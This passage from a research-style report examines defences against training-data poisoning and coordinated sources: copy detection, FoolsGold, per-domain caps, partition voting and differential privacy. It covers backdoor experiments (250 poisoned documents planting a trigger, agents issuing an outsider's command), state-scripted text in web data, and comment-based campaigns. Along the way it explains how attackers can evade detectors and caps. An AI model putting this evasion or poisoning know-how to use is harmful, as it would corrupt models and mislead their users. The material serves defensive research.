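Copy detection made no real difference on books, helped a good deal on flights and made results worse on weather, where independent sources naturally report similar numbers. A developer who applied it to every subject would improve results on some and worsen them on others, and would need checked answers to know which. Waguih and Berti-Équille also found that no method did much better than guessing when most sources were unreliable and each question had few different wrong answers. Claim A is such a case, since 60 of 66 domains state the same falsehood.

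### FoolsGold

Some researchers in federated learning look for coordination in each participant's effect on a model. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model without handing over their data. Each participant trains on its own data and sends a server an update, which is a list of changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the updates.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed how easily fake participants can exploit this. Ten honest participants, each holding the images of one digit, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Two fake participants then joined with images of the digit 1 labelled as 7, and the resulting model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

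Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that fake participants who share a goal send unusually similar updates. The server adds up each participant's past updates and compares every two totals by the angle between them, much as semantic deduplication compares embeddings. A participant's weight starts from

1 − (its highest similarity to any other participant)

The server reduces the penalty for a participant who resembles a more suspicious one, because honest participants sometimes resemble suspicious ones. It then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and moves the rest towards 0 or 1. Without this last step, 990 fake participants beat ten honest ones, because the fake participants' small weights added up to a large total.

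With it, FoolsGold stopped all 990. Fung and colleagues also ran tests with five fake participants and ten honest ones, varying how much the participants' data overlapped. The attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of the targeted images in every case. A larger group of fake participants is easier to detect because it gives the server more matching updates to compare.

FoolsGold does not stop a single attacker, because it relies on attackers resembling one another. In a test on records of network traffic, it also wrongly penalised an honest participant. Attackers who know the method can evade it by measuring how similar their updates are to one another and sending harmful ones only when the similarity is low. They then need more fake participants. At one strict setting, they needed at least ten for every honest participant who held opposing data.

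FoolsGold does worse on language models. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had malicious participants train a shared model to answer harmful requests. The attack could lower the model's safety score by 70 percentage points, and six existing defences, including FoolsGold, raised it by at most four. Ye and colleagues explain that learning to answer a harmful request in detail changes a model much as learning to answer an ordinary one does.

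A developer could calculate the model update that each web domain's pages would cause, even though web pages do not arrive as updates from known participants. These updates would probably reflect language, subject and style far more than any single claim. Pages for and against claim A might therefore produce similar updates, and two unconnected flood archives might appear to be one group.

### Obstacles in training text

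The methods for bookstores and state capitals start from a table of questions and answers, while training data consists of prose. A developer would first have to extract the claims, probably by running a language model over billions of documents, and then match different descriptions of the same event. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, warn that working from text adds noise and uncertainty. If the extraction software misreads two pages in the same way, the shared error looks like copying. Extraction software also misses much of what a text contains. In one task the survey describes, 62% of the correct answers were each found by only one or two of 18 extraction systems.

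Many statements can't be checked against a single right answer. Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that science fiction fans may give the Star Wars films similar ratings, and people with the same politics may answer a set of questions alike, without copying one another. Most methods in the survey also assume that each question has exactly one true answer, but even a question as simple as who wrote a book can have several.

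The independence of small sites is also hard to judge, because two of them may share only one claim. The table below gives the probability that two sites are independent after they give the same answer to one question. Both sites are right 80% of the time, and π and *c* are again 0.8.

| What the two sites share | Probability of independence |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 |
| One of 50 possible wrong answers, which the software knows to be wrong | 0.02 |
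| The wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, which the software knows to be wrong | 0.49 |
| An answer that the software takes to be right | 0.77 |

A single shared error is strong evidence of copying if there were many possible wrong answers, but disputed claims often have only two possible answers, yes and no. A more serious problem is that the software can count agreement on claim A as a shared error only if it already rates the claim as possibly false. Because 60 domains support claim A, software that relies on votes is likely to rate it as true. The organisation can make copying even harder to detect by filling its sites with accurate text on everything else. Li, Gao and colleagues note that copy detection becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source, since they then share few errors.

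Sources that don't copy each other also make the same mistakes. The calculation for the state capitals treats all 50 wrong answers as equally likely, but someone who does not know the capital of New York State will probably guess New York City. If half of all wrong answers were "New York", the shared error would be only about twice as likely with copying as without it, instead of 47 times as likely. A developer can instead estimate how common each mistake is, but would have to do this for every question.

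Honest sources can also depend on one another. The assumed correlation of 0.1 for claim B may be too low if the local archive holds the only original record and the other five sites learned of the event from it, as happens with many rare facts. With a correlation of 0.9, the six sites would count as 1.09 independent sources, slightly less than the organisation's 1.11.

A coordinated group can also vary its errors on purpose. Suppose two of the organisation's sites share one false answer out of 50 possible ones, which is 200 times as likely if there was copying as if the sites are independent. With almost no effort, a writing tool can then give each site its own version of three minor details, such as the name of an engineer, without changing the main claim. Each disagreement multiplies the ratio by 0.2, so the three reduce it to 1.6, and the probability of independence rises from 0.02 to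 0.71.

The computation needed to compare all pairs of sources is a smaller obstacle than it seems, even though it can be large. The sample that Wettig and colleagues studied has 14.7 million web domains, which form about 108 trillion pairs. In Waguih and Berti-Équille's tests, copy detection took more than 90 minutes on 10,000 sources and exceeded their time or memory limits on a dataset with 771,132 sources. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that FoolsGold has the same weakness, because the number of comparisons it makes grows with the square of the number of participants.

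But most pairs of websites share no claims. Li, Dong and colleagues list the sources behind each shared answer, start with the answers most likely to be wrong, and compare only sources that appear in the same list. On data from 3,182 bookstores, this reduced the time from 11,536 seconds to 48, and incremental updates between rounds reduced it to 8. For web text, extracting the claims would probably take more computation than comparing them.

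### What a workable version would need

Truth discovery is already used to build databases of facts for search engines. The published training pipelines for Olmo 3, K2-V2, FineWeb2 and Beam instead weight text by quality, topic or number of copies. None of those weights depends on whether two sources tend to be wrong together. Salesforce's pipeline comes closer because it records how many web domains carry the same text, but it counts only copies that software can recognise.

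A developer adding independence weights could start with subjects on which pages contradict one another. Li, Gao and colleagues explain that questions on which all sources agree contribute little to estimates of reliability, and one team got better results after removing those questions. Focusing on disagreements would also mean the developer didn't have to extract every claim in the dataset.

Developers could use provenance records to set each pair's starting probability of independence, instead of using 0.8 for every pair. Two sites that share several master texts, or that appeared on the same server in the same month, might start at 0.05. If they then give the same false answer to a yes-or-no question, the probability falls to 0.01 if the software correctly treats the answer as false, and to 0.04 if it wrongly treats the answer as true. The developer would therefore not depend entirely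 on knowing which claim is false. This is the most promising way to use the method against claim A, although it works only for groups that leave such traces.

The developer would also have to estimate dependence separately for each subject. Berti-Equille and colleagues note that a political site may copy its national coverage but do its own reporting on local politics. Two newspapers that print the same agency report should count as one source for that report but as separate sources for news about their own towns.

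Training weights, however, apply to whole pages, so reducing a page's weight because it contains a copied claim can also reduce the weight of the only surviving record of a flood. A minimum weight for every page would protect such records, but it would have to be very low. If each of the organisation's 60 domains kept a weight of at least 0.1, their claim would have a total weight of at least 6, more than claim B's. A page whose claims appear nowhere else doesn't need a minimum, because a single source always has an effective number of 1.

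Finally, the developer would need to measure both missed connections and false ones. One test would add several invented networks of sites to a dataset, use a writing tool to vary their wording and minor details, and count how many of the sites the software connects. The same test should include groups of unconnected local archives, newspapers and hobbyists, to show how often the software wrongly reduces their weight.

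## Planted behaviours that need only a fixed number of documents

Deduplication, caps and independence weights all reduce how much of the training data one group supplies. The case for using them against poisoning, which means placing text in training data in order to change the resulting model, is a short argument:

1. A group's leverage grows with its share of the training data.
2. Curation limits that share.
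3. Curation therefore limits the group's leverage.

The second premise holds only as far as the developer can tell which documents come from the same group. The first premise is roughly right for some effects but wrong for simple planted behaviours (backdoors).

### 250 documents at every size

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents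 through each dataset and ran each setup three times. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

If the outcome depended on a group's share of the data, larger models would need many more poisoned documents. The third column below shows how many they would need to match the share that 250 documents have in the smallest model's standard dataset.

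| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed if share decided | Actual share of 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 833 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2,917 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 5,417 | 0.00016% |

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the behaviour and 100 were too few. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The behaviour also appeared after the models had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much other text they had been trained on by then.

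A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The team resumed training from a saved copy and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned documents switched about equally often. The main exception was that poisoned documents had less effect when many of them were used in the same update to the model. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, which would make poisoned documents more effective when they are scattered thinly through the data.

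The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a dataset of *n* examples of which β are poisoned, the success rate was close to

0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The team cautions that other formulas would fit the same results. The number also depends on the training settings. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching trigger, changing only the size of each training adjustment moved the requirement from 20 examples to 90. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training. The more general finding is that adding clean text hardly changes the number of poisoned examples needed.

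### Why other text does not dilute a trigger

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's answers match the proportions in its training data. If 120 texts state claim A and 12 state claim B after deduplication, the model would give claim A 91% of the time. Adding 1,200 more texts that state claim B would lower that to 9%. The added texts have this effect because they address the same question as the texts that state claim A.

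A phrase that occurs only in one group's 250 documents has no such competition. The group wrote all the text that follows the phrase in the training data, and adding a billion documents without the phrase doesn't change that. Only documents that contain the phrase and continue normally would reduce the group's share, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write them. The name of an obscure person or product could work in much the same way, since one group may have written everything the model reads about it.

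Proportions can't be the whole explanation, because 100 documents also supplied all the text after the trigger and still failed. The model has to be trained on the pattern often enough to learn it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses backdoors in a model simple enough to solve exactly. In a purely linear version, if the poisoned share is cut to a hundredth, the trigger has to be ten times stronger to have the same effect. If the model can learn the trigger as a separate feature, the trigger has to be only about three times stronger. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes in either case, so normal testing would not reveal the backdoor. This helps explain why tiny shares can be enough, but the share still matters somewhat in the theory, so the theory doesn't show that the number of documents needed is fixed.

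Clean data can make a backdoor harder to notice. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with images of handwritten digits. A model trained only on poisoned images misbehaved on the kind of digit they showed, even without the trigger. Adding correctly labelled images tied the misbehaviour to the trigger. Planting the behaviour still required a minimum number of poisoned images, however many clean ones the training data included.

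### Effects that do depend on share

The first premise holds better for effects spread over many inputs. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text of small language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This decline grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the poisoned share of fine-tuning data also determined how strongly a model came to favour a chosen target. Poisoning 2,000 examples among 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 among 10,000. Comments posted on public pages shift a model's preferences more when they make up more of its training text, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

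Claim A is closer to these cases than to a backdoor, because other people write about the same event. Limiting the organisation's share should therefore still reduce its influence on that question, though it would do little to stop the organisation from planting a trigger.

### Harder behaviours and larger models

Gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic's summary of the research leaves open whether the pattern holds for more harmful ones. Later work suggests that some need more than 250 documents. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a harmful behaviour took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, and that none took hold with fewer than 750 examples.

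The most demanding test so far concerns agents, models that act on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned text. They then trained each model further to act as an agent, using only clean data, and checked whether it would issue an outsider's command at least once in 32 attempts when a trigger appeared.

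None of Hu and colleagues' five runs with 250 poisoned documents produced a success. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts in one setting and 10.5% in a harder one. In the harder setting, the rate was 1.4% with 2,500 documents and 0.8% with 50,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this reversal to chance, since each figure comes from one run.

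Their results do not show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. In the harder setting, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Larger models were otherwise easier to poison, so the extra clean text may have diluted the effect. But this is only one pair of runs, and results varied widely between runs even with the same settings, so the evidence is weak.

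It is also uncertain how long a planted behaviour lasts. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching behaviour. Training aimed directly at it, with German questions answered in English, reduced its success rate almost to zero in Pythia. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. However, a developer would not normally know which behaviour to train against. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary later training did not remove the behaviour they had planted when 0.1% of the text was poisoned.

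The largest run by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens. The main Olmo 3 mixture has about 23 times as many, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size. Some evidence suggests that a model's size does not protect it. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more quickly.

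These experiments also assume that the poisoned documents reach the training data. Anthropic argues that getting them there is an attacker's main difficulty, and ordinary curation helps most at this stage. The average web page that survived filtering and deduplication for Olmo 3 got 0.55 exposures, so a group would need about 455 surviving pages of average quality to get 250 exposures. If all its pages reached a tier that the developers repeat seven times, it would need only 36. It is also unknown whether seven exposures to one document have the same effect as one exposure to each of seven documents.

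### What a cap would have to limit

Because a percentage cap loosens as the dataset grows, it soon allows many times the 250 documents that were enough in the experiments.

| Documents in the training data | Allowed under a cap of 0.01% | Multiple of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 4 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 400 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 4,000 |

To keep a source below 250 documents in a billion, the cap would have to be under 0.000025%. A cap that low would remove most of the text from every newspaper, university and encyclopedia in the dataset.

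A fixed cap on documents per web domain doesn't grow with the data, but a group can still supply 250 documents by using 25 domains under a cap of ten, or 125 under a cap of two. If the organisation behind claim A had enough pages on each of its 60 domains, a cap of five would let it place 300 documents in the data. A cap of two would limit it to 120, which is between the 100 that failed in the experiments and the 250 that worked. A cap that tight might stop the organisation until it bought more domains.

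A cap on the number of documents also does not limit their length. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, and one very long page could contain that much text. A developer would therefore have to limit tokens as well as documents.

The only limit certain to constrain a coordinated group is an absolute cap on the total number of documents it supplies across all domains. For the gibberish behaviour, the results suggest a cap of about 100 documents per group. To enforce it, the developer would have to know which documents come from the same group, and finding most of them may not be enough. If the developer removes 90% of a group's documents, a group that supplied 250 has 25 left, but one that supplied 2,500 still has 250. Removing 90% would always be a large gain if the outcome depended on the documents' share of the training data, but it may achieve nothing when the outcome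 depends on a fixed number of documents.

Independence weighting could in principle reduce the weight of the group's documents, but the methods that detect copying from shared errors are of little use here. Documents that plant a trigger need not answer any question that other sources answer, so they may contain no errors to compare.

### Separate models and a vote

Some methods limit a group's effect without identifying the poisoned text. One is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain how it works:

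1. The developer divides the training data into parts that don't overlap.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All the models vote on each answer, and the answer with the most votes wins.

One changed document affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has *V*₁ votes and the runner-up has *V*₂, the result is therefore safe against any *k* changed documents when

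*V*₁ − *V*₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1

Suppose 25 models vote 17 to 8. The result would survive four changed votes, which could at worst make it 13 to 12, but a fifth could reverse it. The guarantee assumes that a single document can completely control the model trained on its part of the data, so it holds however cleverly a group writes its text.

If the developer assigns documents to parts one by one, 250 documents can reach all 25 models. If the developer assigns whole sources instead, everything from one source goes into the same part, and *k* is then a number of sources rather than documents. The next table shows how many of the 25 parts the organisation's pages would reach if a rule assigned each unit to a part at random.

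| Unit the developer assigns | Units the organisation supplies | Parts it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Page | 600 | 25 |
| Web domain | 60 | About 23 |
| Owner | 1 | 1 |

If the developer groups pages by owner, all 600 pages can change only one vote, and any answer with a lead of three is safe, but grouping by web domain gives almost no protection against this organisation. The mathematics is the same either way, so the protection depends on how well the developer can identify sources.

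The main drawback is that each model sees only a fraction of the data. To guarantee that 250 documents in 250 different parts can't change an answer, the developer needs a lead of at least 501 votes, and so at least 501 models even if they all agree. If 260 billion tokens are split 501 ways, each model gets about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a model trained on all the data. Guarding against one correctly identified source takes only three models that agree, each with about 87 billion tokens and 4.3 billion parameters. Either way, every answer requires running all the models.

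This method also works poorly for rare facts. The six sites that state claim B can appear in at most six of the 25 parts, so if the organisation's pages are confined to one part, at least 18 models will have been trained on neither claim. Their votes would be guesses or "don't know" answers.

Generated text is also harder to protect, because each word depends on the words before it. If a poisoned document changes the first word, a guarantee about the second no longer applies. Many acceptable wordings may also split the vote. Ghitu and Wicker therefore ask how many changes it would take to make one particular harmful output win. Suppose 25 models give three harmless words 9, 8 and 7 votes and a harmful word 1 vote. One change could alter which harmless word wins, but the harmful word needs six more votes to beat the others, so five changes are not enough to make it win.

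They tested the method in fine-tuning, including on models that call software tools, and could guarantee some outputs even if an attacker changed 0.5% of the dataset. In practical tests, voting reduced the success rate of backdoors from 40–48% to below 6%. Fine-tuning keeps the compute manageable because the models can all start from one pretrained model. But a backdoor already in that pretrained model would reach every voting model, and the guarantee would not cover it.

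### Differential privacy and the choice of unit

Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data can affect a single model, without dividing the data. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records appear in a dataset, but the same limit applies to a unit added to poison the model. During training, software calculates the adjustment to the model from each unit, shrinks any adjustment above a set size, and adds random noise to the total.

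Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one unit, *M* the training procedure, and *S* any set of possible models, such as all those with a certain backdoor. The guarantee is

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*) + δ

where ε sets the strength of the protection and δ is a very small allowance for failure. For a group that supplies *k* units, the factor e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε), so the protection weakens exponentially with the size of the group. The table uses ε = 2 and a behaviour that would otherwise appear with a probability of one in a million. It leaves out the δ term, which is negligible in the rows where the limit still means anything.

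| Units from the group | Largest possible increase | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 55 times | 0.005% |
| 5 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 6 | 163,000 times | 16% |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | None |
| 250 | About 10^217 times | None |

With seven or more units, the guarantee no longer rules out any outcome, though the noise may well still prevent the units from planting the behaviour. To limit the combined effect of 250 units to a factor of 7.4, the developer would have to set ε to 0.008, which takes far more noise and would damage the model.

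VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, shows how much a differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. Google trained the model from scratch with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion, using a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit. It split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together.

A document of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, would fall into two or three such sequences. The limit for that one document is therefore a factor of 55 or 403, not 7.4. All 250 documents would fill at least 411 sequences, far too many for the guarantee to impose any meaningful limit. Google's researchers similarly say that the model should learn essentially no fact that appears in only one sequence, but can learn what many sequences repeat. This favours a coordinated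 group, which can repeat its text in many sequences, over a local archive that may state a fact only once.

A developer could instead make the source the unit, by adding up the adjustments from all of a source's text and limiting the total. With ε = 2, an organisation recognised as one source would stay within a factor of 7.4, whether it supplied 250 documents or 250,000. If the developer counted each web domain as a source, the organisation behind claim A would supply 60 units and the factor would be about 10^52.

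Even with perfect records of who wrote what, this would hurt the model's performance. An encyclopedia with millions of articles would have the same limit as a ten-page website, so the model would learn much less from it. There would also be far fewer units than sequences, so the noise needed to hide each one would be averaged out less and do more damage. Even VaultGemma, which used the much smaller unit of a sequence, performed only about as well as ordinary models of its size from five years earlier.

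## Campaigns to shift what a model says on contested subjects

Unlike a trigger phrase, a campaign about a war, a vaccine or a head of state has to compete with text by many unconnected writers. Limiting the campaign's share of the training data should therefore weaken it, but the evidence only partly supports this.

### Coordination, falsehood and intent

Contributors can coordinate without writing anything false, and they can spread falsehoods without meaning to influence a language model.

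| Text | Coordinated | False | Aimed at models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health ministry's vaccine schedule, repeated on many official sites | Yes | No | No |
| News that a government scripts for its own citizens | Yes | Sometimes | Usually not |
| A medical myth that people pass on independently | No | Yes | No |
| Claim A in the running example | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

Deduplication, caps and independence weights respond to coordination. They would reduce the influence of the health ministry and the scripted news, but not of the myth, which spread without coordination. A developer has to check facts to act on falsehood. Evidence of intent, such as a leaked plan, rarely exists when a developer assembles the data.

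The health ministry example is realistic. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small study of official vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries. The results strongly suggest that public health bodies also influence models' answers.

### Tracing state wording in Chinese web text

Most of the work by Waight and colleagues concerns China. They used two collections of articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. The team looked for wording from both collections in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl. That part holds about 189 million documents,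 and its developers had already removed duplicates.

Like MinHash, the search breaks each text into all its runs of five consecutive words. It then compares the two texts' counts of each run, using the same angle measure that semantic deduplication applies to embeddings. If no run repeats within a text, the formula becomes

similarity = (runs that occur in both texts) / √(runs in text 1 × runs in text 2)

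Two documents match if their similarity is at least 0.2. Suppose someone pastes a 500-word scripted article into a page, bringing the page to 3,000 words. The article has 496 five-word runs and the page has 2,996, so their similarity is about 0.41, well above the threshold. Their similarity on MinHash's measure is only 0.17, so FineWeb's settings would almost never detect the pair.

Two research assistants checked a sample of matches with scripted news. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% showed copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other put the figure at 94.8%. Both found more copying at higher similarities.

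The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that named certain political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Waight and colleagues note that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own domain by 41 to 1. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the state's lead, because it counts copied wording for the state but only original pages for Wikipedia. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, matches for state wording outnumbered those for Wikipedia's by about 12 to 1.

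Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, though the true figure may be higher because the team's list of 3,383 Chinese news sites is probably incomplete. Even so, limits by web domain would miss most of this text. The ten domains with the most matches supplied about 21,000 of them, or 0.7%, and three of the ten belonged to a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a fiction site. Blocking every known government and news domain would remove 7.6% of all the Chinese documents, or about 38 documents for each match removed.

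State wording spreads this widely because most matching pages share passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, and many combine several texts on one page. Waight and colleagues think that some sites are required to carry scripts, but that standard official phrases more often spread across the Chinese internet without any direct order. A match therefore shows where the wording came from, but is little evidence of who runs the site or what they believe. A page that quotes an official speech at length to criticise it would match too.

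Tracing shared wording works far better here than counting domains, but it requires a collection of the scripts to compare against. A developer who has one can reduce the weight of matching documents instead of deleting them. Giving each match a tenth of its normal weight would cut state wording from 24% to about 3% of the total weight for the most affected leader or institution.

### Further training on scripted news

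To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained copies of it further on up to 64,000 documents from one of three collections:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length;
- CulturaX documents of similar length that did not match state wording.

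They saved each copy after every 6,400 documents, then used the same English examples to teach all the saved versions to answer questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the saved versions' answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama model that had received only the English examples.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary CulturaX documents both said yes. The copy trained on unscripted state news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news described a democracy.

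The unscripted state news is the most useful comparison because it covers similar events in the same years, so the extra effect of the scripts can't come just from training on more Chinese news. The effect also appeared in answers to questions in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share characters with the training text.

The experiment does not show whether a campaign's share of the training text or its number of documents matters. Scripted articles made up all of the further training text in that condition, whereas state wording appears in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The articles also came last in training, and later text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They obtained similar results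 with the later Llama 3.1.

Their evidence on commercial models is indirect. They took 20-word phrases typical of state articles and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, so the developers had probably trained on such articles. In a separate test, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, against 52.8% for questions about other subjects.

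The same pattern appeared across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This correlation could have other explanations, such as honest differences of opinion between speakers of different languages. The team bases its argument on all six studies together and concedes that no single one is decisive. They later repeated three of the studies, including the phrase test and the country comparison, with the newest models at the time of publication.

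Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. Consistent phrasing also makes the text easy to trace. A campaign that varied its wording to avoid detection might lose some of its effect on the model, though nobody has measured how much.

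### Comments under other people's articles

A campaign can also use pages it does not own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a public page would reach the training data. They took pages from a recent crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text without posting anything on real websites, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used for Olmo 3.

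| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page carries reader comments | 3.4% |
| The extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

Wikipedia, by comparison, supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the final data, so the corresponding share of the final data could be higher. But the estimate assumes that a campaign could post on every page that shows comments, although many sites require a login or have moderators. It is also based on one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

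Deduplicating whole documents made no difference to the result. The added comments averaged about 37 words, which gives 33 runs of five words, so two 500-word articles with the same comment underneath would have a similarity of about 0.03 on the measure MinHash uses. A search for repeated passages could find identical comments if they were long enough. A cap per web domain does not help, because the comments are spread over other people's domains and count against the owners' limits.

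To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They mixed these into the training text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then tested each model on questions that had not appeared in training, and measured how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company. The table gives the largest model's increase, in percentage points, over a model trained on clean text.

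| Campaign's share of training tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example conversations, removed most of the effect, and larger models kept less of it than small ones. Some of the remaining shifts may be due to chance, since they are small and were measured on 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies. The scripted articles in the Llama experiment still had a visible effect after instruction tuning, perhaps because the model had been trained on them in one block just beforehand.

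Before instruction tuning, the effect grew much more slowly than the campaign's share of the text. A cap that cut this share from 0.1% to 0.01% would have barely reduced the effect, and a further tenfold cut would still have left 60% of it.

The results for other model sizes raise further doubt about whether share is the right measure. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more campaign text for a larger model. The next table pairs models trained on similar amounts of campaign text, even though its share of their training data differed tenfold.

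| Parameters | Campaign's share | Campaign tokens | Rise before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

In two of the three pairs, the effect was about the same despite the tenfold difference in share. This looks more like the 250-document result for backdoors than like an effect that depends on the relative shares of competing text. However, larger models may learn more from each token, which would hide some dilution by clean text. There may also have been little text contradicting the promoted claims, since few web pages compare two carmakers' comfort on rough roads. A fair test would keep the model's size and the amount of campaign text constant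 and vary the amount of opposing text.

Graf and colleagues propose several defences. Developers could strip comments during extraction or filter them separately from the article. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post and remove repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings would have a wide effect.

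Stripping comments is the most reliable of these measures. Rewriting the training text with a language model, which some developers do for other reasons, offers less protection. In the team's tests, rewriting removed text meant to make a model produce nonsense but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change its beliefs.

### Medical misinformation

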